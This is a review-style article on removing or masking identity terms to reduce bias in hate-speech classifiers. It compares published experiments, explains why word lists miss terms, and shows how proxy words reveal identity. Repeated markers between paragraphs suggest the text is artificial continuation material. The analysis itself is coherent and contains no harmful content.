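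A likely reason is that the classifier puts more weight on the words that remain in the hateful posts. Those words are also common in harmless Gab posts, but less common in a newspaper. Even among the news articles, both classifiers still flagged about 10% after removal. The listed words were no longer there, so they cannot have caused this. Two of the 20 words that most raised the untreated BERT's scores on Gab, "mosques" and "muhammad", were not on the list.

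Kennedy and colleagues also varied how many words they removed from the bag-of-words classifier's texts, from none to all 25. They chose the words at random and repeated the test five times for each number. As they removed more words, the false positive rate on news articles and the F1 on Gab both fell, and no list length lowered the false positive rate without also lowering F1.

On Stormfront, removal made almost no difference to BERT, which already labeled 92% of the news articles as not hateful. But it raised the score of the bag-of-words classifier, trained on the same sentences, by more than 14 points. The Stormfront data was therefore skewed enough to cause errors in a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. BERT had few of these errors to correct, because it can use the surrounding words.

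In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment, largely with the original code. Without word removal, their BERT model did worse than the original on the Gab data, with 70.5% accuracy on the news articles and an F1 of 60.1%. Removal raised accuracy on the news articles to 84.4%, a slightly larger gain than in the original, and lowered F1 to 57.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. On Stormfront, removal raised accuracy on the news articles from 91.9% to 93.5% and lowered F1 from 56.5% to 55.9%. As in the original, removal brought no improvement on harmless Gab posts. Their precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 116 posts without removal and 140 with it.

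Purohit and colleagues added a new dataset with 6,555 training tweets, on which F1 fell from 51.6% to 49.4%. This result adds little because the 51.6% is slightly too high to match the precision and recall reported with it, and they don't report accuracy on news articles for classifiers trained on these tweets.

Accuracy on news articles is useful only alongside recall, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100%. News articles are also written so differently from social media posts that higher accuracy on them doesn't guarantee fairer treatment of the people who post.

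### Removal and masking on four platforms

To test word removal, Ramponi and Tonelli fine-tuned BERT separately on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, then tested each classifier on all four sources, giving 16 combinations. They altered only the training and development data, so their 40 identity items remained in the test posts. They calculated the false positive rate only on harmless posts containing at least one of these items.

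Each cell in this table gives three false positive rates, first for the untreated classifier, then with removal, then with masking. The rates are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3 / 9.5 / 7.5 | 9.6 / 8.9 / 8.3 | 19.8 / 13.1 / 10.1 | 16.4 / 14.5 / 6.6 |
| Twitter | 29.9 / 17.5 / 12.6 | 11.0 / 7.0 / 5.4 | 41.7 / 28.0 / 24.1 | 40.2 / 21.7 / 11.6 |
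| Gab | 29.2 / 21.9 / 15.0 | 10.0 / 7.0 / 3.2 | 31.4 / 21.5 / 13.6 | 37.7 / 24.2 / 13.0 |
| Stormfront | 17.9 / 20.1 / 14.4 | 5.6 / 7.3 / 4.3 | 25.6 / 22.1 / 18.3 | 15.7 / 15.3 / 9.9 |

The classifier trained on Twitter was the most biased on posts from other platforms. It flagged 41.7% of harmless Gab posts that contained an identity item, and removal reduced this to 28.0%. Across the 12 combinations in which the training and test platforms differ, the average rate was 23.6% originally, 17.2% with removal and 11.8% with masking. Masking had the lowest rate in all 16 combinations. This is strong evidence for masking, though the combinations are not independent, since each classifier appears in four of them.

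Removal raised the false positive rate in two cases, both with the classifier trained on Stormfront. The rate rose from 17.9% to 20.1% on Reddit and from 5.6% to 7.3% on Twitter. Ramponi and Tonelli mention only one of these exceptions in their discussion, but their results include both. Each setting had three runs, and the results varied widely between runs, so either increase could be due to chance. Still, the results show that removal does not reliably help when the untreated classifier is only mildly biased.

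Both methods also made the classifiers slightly worse at detecting hate speech. Ramponi and Tonelli report macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for other posts. On unfamiliar platforms, it fell from 64.0% to 62.6% with removal and 62.0% with masking. On the training platform, it fell from 73.6% to 72.0% with removal and 72.3% with masking. Some results were worse than these averages. For the classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront, removal cut macro F1 from 69.6% to 63.0% but lowered the false positive rate by less than two percentage points.

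The team also tried removing the spurious words unrelated to identity, such as "streets", but this made the bias against identity terms worse. The average false positive rate on unfamiliar platforms rose from 23.6% to 25.6%, and the Twitter classifier's rate on Stormfront rose from 40.2% to 54.2%. This fits their concern that deleting a word shifts its importance to neighbouring words, because the identity terms were among the words that remained.

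Given the gap between removal and masking, the paper questions whether researchers should keep using removal as the standard fairness baseline and proposes masking instead. This is a good argument because masking requires the same word list and about the same effort. If a complicated new method beats removal but not masking, a developer has little reason to adopt it.

### A list that included insults

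Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) had the worst results with these methods in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Civil Comments. To build their list of 120 words, they searched each country's tweets for terms that are unusually common in those a classifier scores as toxic. They kept only words that occur in at least ten toxic and ten harmless comments in the training data.

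They then made two versions of the training comments, masking every listed word with the symbol for unknown words in one and using instance deletion in the other. For the three AUC measures of bias, higher values are better. The average equality gap is 0 when comments with and without a listed word tend to receive the same scores.

| Measure | Untreated | Masking | Instance deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
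| F1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall AUC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average equality gap, toxic comments | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average equality gap, harmless comments | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A gap of 0.25 for harmless comments means roughly that, in 75% of random pairs, the comment with a listed word scores higher than the comment without one. Neither treatment reduced this gap, and four of the five bias measures got slightly worse.

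The fall in F1 is less serious than it looks. Overall AUC barely changed, so the treated classifiers still ranked comments almost as well as before. But as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the scores had shifted enough to change which comments the classifier labelled toxic. A website could probably recover some of the lost F1 by choosing a new threshold.

The list is a bigger problem for conclusions about identity terms, because it contained "muslim" and "liberal" but also "commie" and much stronger insults. The team had sorted the words into four clusters by how much each one changed a classifier's scores when inserted into template sentences. For the cluster made up mostly of strong insults, both treatments raised BPSN AUC from 0.71 to a little over 0.8. For the cluster with terms such as "muslim", "hindu" and "jews", BPSN AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.86. So the only large improvement came from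 making the classifier less sensitive to insults, which are often a legitimate sign of toxicity.

Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the remaining bias comes from DistilBERT's pretraining, because the treated classifiers were trained on labelled comments that contained none of the listed words. This is plausible, but the bias could also come from removing the insults. Without them, the classifier had to learn toxicity from the rest of the comments, including unlisted words that tend to appear in arguments about religion or nationality. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, but listing only the neutral identity terms would help to do so.

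### Why the results differ

The choice of words explains part of the disagreement. Kennedy's list and Ramponi and Tonelli's 40 items contain almost only words that are harmless in themselves, and false positives usually fell with those lists. Ghosh's list mixed such words with insults, so the classifier lost useful evidence as well as misleading evidence.

A second difference is that only Kennedy and colleagues altered the test texts. The other two experiments ran the classifiers on complete sentences, which is a harder test of what they had learned. It also matches what happens when a developer cleans a training set once and then uses the classifier on ordinary comments.

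Removal also tends to help more when the classifier is more biased to begin with. In six of Ramponi and Tonelli's 16 combinations, the untreated classifier had a false positive rate above 29%, and removal cut it by more than 7 points in all six. In the other ten, the rate fell by less than that or rose. This is partly because high rates have more room to fall. Removal will therefore look more effective in an experiment on heavily skewed data than in one on mildly skewed data. Kennedy's two BERT results show the same pattern, with a large gain for Gab and almost none for Stormfront.

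The measures also differ in how they are affected by a classifier that flags less readily. Accuracy on harmless articles and the false positive rate both improve whenever this happens. A treatment that lowers all scores by the same amount would therefore look like a success in Kennedy's news test, but it would not change Ghosh's BPSN AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Testing with the list used for removal

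All three experiments share a weakness, which is that the researchers measured bias on texts chosen because they contain the same words the researchers had removed. The results therefore don't measure bias for "deaf" or "elderly", which none of the tests for Gab, Stormfront or the four platforms covered. The problem is much worse when the test consists of template sentences, because a treated classifier can then get a perfect score without having learned anything.

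Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, show how this happens. They measure bias by swapping identity terms. For a comment x, they replace its identity term with each of the others and average the change in the classifier's score f:

gap(x) = average over all swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

They then average the gap over many comments. One of their methods, which they call blindness, is masking with IDENTITY as the placeholder.

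Write r(x) for the masked version of x. The classifier now gives each text the score f(r(x)). If x is "Some people are gay" and x′ is "Some people are straight", then r(x) and r(x′) are both "Some people are IDENTITY", and

|f(r(x)) − f(r(x′))| = 0

whatever f is. A classifier with random weights would also score zero, as long as it always gave identical texts identical scores. The same holds for deletion. A gap of zero on listed terms is therefore a property of the find-and-replace step, and it offers no evidence about the classifier.

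For a more informative test, Garg and colleagues randomly divided the 50 terms on Dixon's list. They masked 35 and held out the other 15, including three two-word terms that their method could not mask. They trained a neural network on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured the gap on short, harmless comments from another forum. For the 35 listed terms, masking reduced the gap from 0.140 to zero, which the method guarantees. For the held-out terms, the gap barely changed, from 0.091 without masking to 0.090 with it.

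Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College found the same in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*. They used Civil Comments because the original forum data is private. Masking reduced the gap for listed terms from 0.064 to zero, but the gap for held-out terms was 0.175 without masking and 0.179 with it.

Equal scores can also be equally wrong. Garg and colleagues give the scores of five harmless sentences:

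| Sentence | Untreated | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In the untreated classifier, the gap between the "straight" sentence and the other four averages (0.96 + 0.26 + 0.44 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.42. Masking makes the first four scores equal by raising three of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags one of the five sentences before masking and four after. Masking also widens the gap between "straight" and "Christian" from 0.02 to 0.45, because only one of them is on the list. The placeholder alone scores 0.54, presumably because it replaces every listed term in the training data, including those that mostly appeared in abuse.

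Results were better on real comments, most of which contain more evidence than these sentences do. Methods that narrowed the gap generally flagged fewer harmless comments with identity terms, but they also caught fewer toxic ones. Masking reduced the average difference between terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed from 8.4 to 3.9 percentage points, but increased the average difference in recall from 8.2 to 11.4 points. Differences remained even though the classifier could not tell the listed terms apart, because people write different kinds of comments about different groups. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

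Word removal loses some recall because it treats all groups alike. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", but the classifier receives the same text for both once the identity terms are removed. If raters label the two differently, it must get one wrong. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. These pairs are more common among toxic comments, so the team focused on harmless comments when measuring the gap.

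Real comments make a better test than templates, but comments about different groups differ in more than the identity term. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measured how much this matters for general language models used as hate speech classifiers. In its tests, one of these models, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. In matched sentences that differed only in the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent bias came from other differences between the sentences.

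Swap tests and tests on real comments can even give opposite results. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and added copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped. For race, the average change in score after a swap fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but on real comments, their measure of the difference in false positive rates between Black and white people rose from 0.50 to 5.88.

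A fair test of word removal therefore needs identity terms that are not on the list, harmless real texts that contain them, and a measure of how much abuse the classifier still catches. *NLPGuard* (2024) describes a system that partly avoids the limits of a fixed list. It edits a toxicity classifier's training data, retrains the classifier, and then identifies which words now matter most to its predictions. It checks whether any of these words refer to protected attributes such as race or religion, so it can detect when the classifier has replaced one identity term with another. But the system's standard of fairness is still that a classifier makes no explicit use of protected attributes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, judges that standard generally insufficient because other information in the data can reveal the same attributes.

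### What a weak baseline is good for

Word removal needs only a list and a few lines of code. It works with any classifier that a developer can retrain, has no settings to tune and adds no computation when the classifier is used. A more complicated method should outperform removal, and comparing the two shows how much of its benefit comes from the added complexity. Kennedy's team tested its own method, which penalises the classifier for relying on listed words, and found it about as accurate as removal on news articles. If the team had compared it only with untreated BERT, the whole 12-point gain would have looked like an achievement of the new method. Its advantage over removal was that it kept more of the recall on the Gab data.

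Removal is also useful for diagnosis. Deleting the listed words from both training and test texts shows what a classifier does without them. Kennedy's classifiers still flagged 10% of news articles after this deletion, for reasons that no change to the 25 listed words can fix. Deleting the words only from the training texts shows how a classifier treats an identity term for which it has seen no labelled examples. Any remaining reaction to the term must come from pretraining or from similar words and contexts in the training data. Panda and colleagues have used removal in a related way to study pretrained models.

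Some researchers now use masking as one step in a larger method. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) combine it with two kinds of swapping to produce extra training examples. The combination improved their score on Garg's swap test, but they stress that swapping methods depend heavily on how complete the list of terms is. *COFT* (2026) masks identity terms in prompts to a language model and compares the model's predictions with and without the mask as the model writes its answer. It masks terms instead of deleting them because deletion changes the syntax and shifts the position of every later word. For the same reason, it uses three placeholders for a term that the model splits into three pieces.

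Some recent comparisons of ways to reduce bias in classifiers do not include word removal as a baseline. Wang and colleagues tested six established methods on BERT and found that none improved every measure. They left removal out of their main comparison, though they cite work from 2025 that uses explanations of a classifier's decisions to find sensitive words and removes them before training. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) also omits removal, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that give more weight to under-represented or poorly served groups.

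Identity-term bias, the problem that word removal addresses, persists. In Surana's test, an ordinary fine-tuned DistilBERT had an error rate 16.5 percentage points higher on comments that mention gay or lesbian people than on comments that mention no group. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. Without removal or masking among the methods compared, readers cannot tell how much of any improvement in such figures a simple find-and-replace would have achieved.

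## Why word lists miss terms

Removing listed words does little to reduce bias for identity terms that are not on the list, as Garg and colleagues found with the 15 terms they held out. Lists miss terms for several reasons. The people who write a list may not have thought of a group, or may not know what it is called in another country or language. People also misspell names, coin new ones and give old words new meanings. Some words name a group only occasionally, so a developer may leave them out on purpose.

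### Groups the authors did not think of

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, measured what happens when a list lacks the group that a dataset is about. They used Kennedy and colleagues' method, which leaves the listed words in the text and penalises the classifier during training for relying on them. The results show how much that method depends on its list, but deleting the listed words might have had different effects.

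The team fine-tuned BERT on 4,000 English tweets, 45% of them misogynistic. To measure bias, it used 1,464 template sentences built around 12 words for women, including "wife", "girl" and "mother". Only two of the 12 words, "woman" and "women", are on Kennedy's list. The team trained the classifier once with the full list and once with those two words removed from the list.

| Treatment | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | F1 on real tweets |
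|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.666 | 70.2% |
| Full list | 0.781 | 0.766 | 60.5% |
| List without "woman" and "women" | 0.686 | 0.674 | 43.7% |

With the two words missing from the list, nearly all the benefit disappeared, and subgroup AUC fell below that of the untreated classifier. The loss in F1 grew. The penalty still applied to the other terms on the list, such as "mexican" and "islamic", which help little in a dataset about women. However, this method's results varied widely over ten runs, so chance could explain the small shortfall against the untreated classifier and perhaps part of the larger drop.

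The full list raised the average subgroup AUC across 12 words by 7 points, although it contained only two of them. If those two words accounted for the whole gain, each would have had to improve by about 43 points. The benefit therefore probably spread to similar words, such as "girl" and "wife", which a pretrained model already treats much like "woman". Leaving a synonym off the list may therefore matter less than leaving out a whole group, at least for methods that keep the words in the text.

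The same method did much worse on a second dataset, where the list included fewer of the tested terms. Attanasio and colleagues trained on 5,082 tweets with many kinds of targets and tested with Dixon's template sentences. Kennedy's list contains nine of the 50 terms in those sentences. Subgroup AUC was 0.694 without the method and 0.562 with it. The data may partly explain this result, since 88% of the tweets were hateful.

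The team also looked for the words for which an untreated BERT had learned to use the least context. For the misogyny tweets, the top ten were mostly insults and sexual terms, but they included "girls", which is not on Kennedy's list.

### Other countries

Dixon's list includes "latinx" and "african american", but no caste and no ethnic group within India, Nigeria or Pakistan. To find biased words that such lists miss, Ghosh and colleagues scored 73 million tweets with Perspective and searched for words typical of the high-scoring ones. The tweets came from seven countries where many people write in English: India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

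The search found between 260 words (for Jamaica) and 666 words (for India) per country. Many are insults or political nicknames and would not belong on a list of identity terms. Others are ordinary names for groups, such as "hindu" and "pakistani".

A word list written in the United States can overlook identity terms used elsewhere. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. Tamilians are the Tamil-speaking people of southern India, and "Tamilian" is on neither Dixon's list nor Kennedy's. Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving a sentence with a Hindi obscenity 0.10 and the same sentence with its English equivalent 0.97. Ghosh and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

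The team then asked people in each country how offensive the words were, collecting five ratings for each of 250 words. In India, raters found the group that included "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than a group that hardly affected Perspective's scores. Words that local people consider unremarkable were therefore affecting the scores. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "maggot", more offensive than the words that hardly affected the scores. Someone outside a country can easily misjudge which words are harmless there.

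### Other languages

A developer who needs a list in another language might translate an English one. Attanasio and colleagues translated Kennedy's list with Google Translate and used it with 5,000 Italian tweets, about half of them misogynistic. On template sentences, subgroup AUC fell from 0.473 without treatment to 0.455 with the translated list, but F1 averaged over both classes improved from 39.7% to 46.3%. On real tweets, F1 fell from 83.6% to 81.7%. The test was also poorly suited to this purpose, because every method for which the team could compute subgroup AUC scored below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

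The Italian test used 18 words for women, including "casalinga" (housewife), "nonna" (grandmother) and "fidanzata" (girlfriend or fiancée). Only "donna" (woman) and "donne" (women) have equivalents on Kennedy's list.

A translated list also covers only the groups chosen for the original. Kennedy's list, translated into Italian, has a word for Mexicans but none for Romanians or Albanians, two of the largest immigrant groups in Italy. One English word can also become several in translation. "White" has four forms in Italian, depending on gender and number, and a list used for exact matching must include all of them.

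### Inflections, misspellings and longer names

Even in English, which has few word endings, one term can appear in many forms. Klu and Sethi tried to record them all in TIDAL, the 15,123-entry list they published in *TIDE*. They started with 1,419 terms and asked linguists to add grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations with words for people, such as "trans folks". This added 13,709 forms, nearly ten for each original term. At that ratio, Dixon's 50 terms would need about 480 more entries.

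A short list can catch some of these forms. Any program that deletes "trans" will also alter "trans folks", and matching by dictionary form covers regular plurals. Misspellings are harder to catch because people can misspell a word in any number of ways.

Some groups have names made entirely of ordinary words. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes HolisticBias, a list researchers at Meta made to test language models. Its terms for disabled people include "hard of hearing" and "with a limb difference". A list of single words misses these phrases, since nobody would delete every "hard" or "limb" from a dataset. The omission matters because classifiers react to the phrases too. In a test by Smith and colleagues, an offensiveness classifier tended to flag sentences where people said they had a limb difference.

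### New and coded words

A word list is out of date as soon as people start using a word that its compilers did not know. *Hatevolution* (2025), which tests 20 language models on changing hate speech, distinguishes between newly coined words and old words that acquire new meanings. New meanings are harder to notice because the words are already in dictionaries. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that an outdated list misses new abuse and flags words that have become harmless.

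Some words change because people want to avoid detection. A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful meaning for a few. For example, some antisemites use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 such expressions, mostly from American politics, with over 1,000 variants. They put dog whistles, slurs and ordinary group names into 237 hateful sentence templates and ran the results through Perspective, which gave the sentences lower toxicity scores with dog whistles than with ordinary group names.

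The hateful part of each sentence was the same in both versions, so some of Perspective's score for the ordinary version must have come from the identity term, the group's name. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary names, possibly because Perspective did not recognise some of them as referring to groups.

Word removal deletes the ordinary names but leaves coded words in the training texts, and a classifier may then learn them as signs of abuse. This helps when a writer is using the code, but Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most entries in their glossary also have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. Antisemites have used "bankers" as code, but most people who write about bankers mean people who work in banks. Adding the word to a list of identity terms would delete it from all of those texts.

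People who compile word lists also have trouble finding coded words, because users have no reason to explain them. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, then a leading language model, for examples of dog whistles. It produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary over many attempts. It found 69% of those used in formal politics but only 13% of those that originated online. Later models are much more capable, but recently coined expressions will be scarce in any model's training data.

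Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether programs could find the missing entries by giving each program a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and having it search for the rest. One standard method looks for words that occur in similar contexts to the known ones. On about 300,000 posts from Gab, it found 4% of the remaining dog whistles, and only 1.6% of its suggestions were correct, so a person would have to check about 60 candidates for each real find. The team's own method, which has a language model read posts similar to those with known dog whistles, improved the combined score for precision and recall by 2 to 20 percentage points.

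The same experiment shows that a list can include expressions that don't appear in the posts being searched and still miss terms that do. Only 77 of the 340 expressions in Mendelsohn's glossary occurred in the Gab posts. Some of the others may never have been popular there, and some may have gone out of use, which tends to happen once outsiders recognise them.

### Words with several meanings

Developers have a good reason to leave some identity terms off a list, because the same words have other meanings. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) uses paired sentences to show that "black" can describe a person or a dress, and "straight" more often describes a line or an answer than a person's sexuality. The problem grows over time as words gain meanings. *HALTT* (2026), a historical dictionary of hateful language, records 117 meanings for 19 words, of which 73 are neutral and 44 are derogatory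 or hateful.

Listing longer phrases instead of single words only partly solves the problem of words with several meanings. *The Pile* (2021), which introduces a large collection of text for training language models, examines which words appear near mentions of racial groups. It searches for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" alone often do not refer to race. This search excludes phrases like "black dress", but it also misses "Black voters" and "blacks".

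Ambiguous words can cause false positives in texts unrelated to any social group. In every chess game, black and white attack and threaten each other. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020) drew on 681,995 comments on YouTube chess videos to collect 1,000 that existing classifiers had flagged as hate speech and people had confirmed were harmless. Deleting "black" and "white" regardless of meaning might help here, because they could no longer trigger the classifier, but it would also reduce "white attacks black" to "attacks".

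Deleting ambiguous words does more damage as the list grows, because many of the less obvious identity terms are common words with another main meaning. HolisticBias includes "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are short for pansexual, asexual and polyamorous. If one in 50 uses of "pan" referred to a person's sexuality, a program that deleted the word would remove 49 unrelated uses, such as those in recipes, for each identity term.

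A program can try to tell a word's meanings apart. Klu and Sethi tested filters that accept a match only if it describes a person, so that "black" counts in "black woman" but not in "black dress". The filters rejected too many real identity mentions, and plain whole-word matching did better overall on Civil Comments, with an F1 of 91%. Large language models can use more of the context. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues used them in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) to separate coded from ordinary uses of the same expressions, and collected 16,550 examples of coded use.

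### Why a list never catches up

Some gaps would remain even if nobody coined a new word, because of how word frequencies are distributed. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If f(r) is the frequency of the r-th most common word, then

f(r) ≈ C / rˢ

where C is a constant and s is close to 1. With s = 1, the hundredth word occurs a hundredth as often as the first. A few words therefore make up much of any text, and a very large number of words are each extremely rare.

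A word usually shows up only once a collection is large enough for it to be expected at least once. In a collection of n words, that means n × f(r) must be about 1 or more, which holds for ranks up to about (Cn)^(1/s). The number of different words, V, therefore grows with the size of the collection:

V(n) ≈ K × n^β

This is Heaps' law, where K is a constant. For s above 1, β is about 1/s, and in English text it is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. If β is 0.5, a collection 100 times as large has 10 times as many different words. The growth slows but does not stop, because larger collections contain new names, spellings and coinages. A list that covers every identity term in a sample of comments will miss some when a website applies it to millions of comments.

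Suppose that the 15,123 entries in TIDAL were all the identity terms there are and that their frequencies followed Zipf's law with s = 1. A list of the k most common terms would then cover this share of all identity mentions:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15,123)

| Number of terms on the list | Share of identity mentions covered |
|---|---|
| 25 (as many as Kennedy's list) | 37% |
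| 50 (as many as Dixon's list) | 44% |
| 594 (as many as HolisticBias) | 68% |
| 9,100 | 95% |

Real identity terms may be more concentrated than this, in which case short lists would do better, but no real list consists of exactly the most common terms. Either way, the first few dozen terms help a lot, and each further gain takes many more entries than the last.

A list can cover 95% of mentions and still leave out an important term, because coverage doesn't weight groups separately. Six of the terms that Dixon and colleagues counted in the Wikipedia data were "black", "gay", "homosexual", "muslim", "queer" and "heterosexual". A list with all of them except "queer" would cover 96% of their combined appearances. Yet comments with "queer" were five times as likely as average to be toxic, the second-highest ratio of the six.

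A word list can miss a whole group even when it covers most identity mentions. Suppose a forum has 100,000 identity mentions and a list covers 95,000 of them. The most common terms refer to the most discussed groups, so the 5,000 missed mentions fall mainly on small groups. A group with 200 mentions, spread over several names and spellings, could be missing entirely. Adding all its names would raise coverage by only 0.2 percentage points, so a developer who watches that figure would have little reason to add them.

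Rare terms can also become skewed by chance. If 9.6% of the comments in a dataset are toxic, a term that has no connection with abuse and occurs in three comments has about a 2.6% chance of appearing in at least two toxic ones. Among 1,000 such terms, about 26 would appear mostly in toxic comments. Methods that choose words by frequency or rank would probably miss them because each occurs so seldom.

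### Longer lists

Researchers have responded by making much longer lists, and how they extend a list affects which gaps it closes. Smith and colleagues began HolisticBias with terms they thought of themselves, then added related words with the help of software. They also asked more than two dozen people to suggest terms from their own experience, including disability experts and members of Black, Latino, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities. The resulting list has 594 terms in 13 categories, including body type and social class, which most earlier lists omit. It revealed habits that a shorter list would not have tested, such as a chatbot replying "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentioned being hard of hearing or being an autistic father.

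Klu and Sethi relied more on reference works, including United Nations population tables, a catalogue of about 1,500 religions and 650 ethnic groups, and glossaries from LGBTQ organisations. This gives TIDAL far more names of peoples and religions than HolisticBias, which by its own account has only a handful of nationalities. But TIDAL covers only three broad categories: race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and sexual orientation and gender. It leaves out disability and age, which Dixon's 50 terms include.

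Some evidence suggests that the extra length helps. Klu and Sethi trained toxicity classifiers to give similar scores to a comment with and without its identity terms, using either a short keyword list or TIDAL to find the terms. Deleting a term changed the classification 0.29 percentage points less often for classifiers trained with TIDAL. This is a small gain for a list of over 15,000 entries, but the test used the terms on the short list, so it could not measure any benefit for the groups that only TIDAL covers.

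Software can make a list longer without making it much broader. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) built a list for measuring stereotypes in text that language models write in ten South Asian languages. The other lists contain names of groups, but this one contains words associated with groups, such as "housewife" and "lonely", so it would be a poor choice for word removal. The team found 301 terms in research on South Asian society, added synonyms by hand to reach 342, and then used software to expand the list to 923.

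The longer list still lacked stereotypes about men without children. Rinki and colleagues had consulted research that discussed childlessness as a stigma for women, and synonyms of terms about women did not fill the gap. They noticed the gap only when a model wrote that a childless Muslim man could be expected to have few interests or passions. The software also returned synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Earlier work had linked "orthodox" to Muslims, but its synonyms were connected with Judaism, so the team replaced the word with "traditional" and searched again.

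### The case for lists

One advantage of a word list is that anyone can read it to see whether the developer considered, for example, Tamils or deaf people. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who work without a list cannot be sure that they have included everyone, and cannot be held to account for whom they left out. A list also makes errors easier to trace, because a tester can see which term caused a problem and check whether that term is just rare.

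Lists are also easy to use. Klu and Sethi compared several ways of finding identity terms and judged matching against a comprehensive list the most practical, although a specially trained model scored slightly higher. When they showed the matches to people labelling comments, the typical time per judgement fell from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds, and the labellers agreed more closely.

HolisticBias and the dog whistle glossary both invite the public to submit terms. Adding "Tamilian" to a list takes seconds, though the developer then has to retrain the classifier. But somebody has to notice that the term is missing and know where to report it, and small groups have fewer people to do so.

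Methods that train classifiers without a word list avoid these gaps during training, but researchers still need a list to test whether they work. Attanasio and colleagues call the reliance on predefined terms a severe limitation and propose a training method that doesn't use them. They measured the remaining bias with template sentences built from three lists of identity terms, with 12, 18 and 50 entries.

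## How the remaining words still reveal identity

Removing every identity term in every spelling would still leave clues to identity. A biography that mentions a husband and a yoga class is probably about a woman, even if "she" and "woman" have been removed. "Husband" and "yoga" are proxy words, which don't name a group but occur more often with one group than with another, so a model can use them to infer identity.

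Most of the evidence on proxy words comes from online biographies and job applications rather than abusive comments. The pronouns in a biography usually show whether it is about a man or a woman, so researchers can delete them and check whether a program can still predict the person's gender from the remaining words.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose that a text is equally likely to be about group A or group B, and that it contains three words that are each 1.5 times as common in texts about A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each word:

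odds of A = 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375

Odds of 3.375 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.375 / 4.375, or 77%. One such word alone gives 60%, and two give 69%. Weaker clues are also enough if there are many of them. Ten words that are each only 1.1 times as common in texts about A give 72%.

A sensible list would not include words so weakly linked to a group. In this example, a word with a ratio of 1.5 has a PMI with group A of log₂(1.5 / 1.25), or about 0.26 bits, which is roughly a quarter of the PMI between "Muslim" and toxicity in the Wikipedia data. Thousands of ordinary words could have a PMI of 0.26 bits with a group.

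The multiplication assumes that the words are independent within each group, meaning that texts about A that contain the first word are no more likely than other texts about A to contain the second, and the same holds for B. Real words often aren't independent. "Husband" and "children" tend to appear together because people mention their families in one sentence, so multiplying by the second word's ratio overstates what it adds. If the three words always appeared together, they would count as one clue and the probability would stay at 60%. Clues can also cancel out, since most texts contain some words that are more common with the other group.

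Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, use the same kind of multiplication to estimate which person a Facebook comment addresses. They replaced the addressees' names and 66 gendered terms such as "woman", but other words still revealed gender. For example, their data included 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to one male player, so a program that answered "woman" for every comment to a tennis player would be right 86% of the time.

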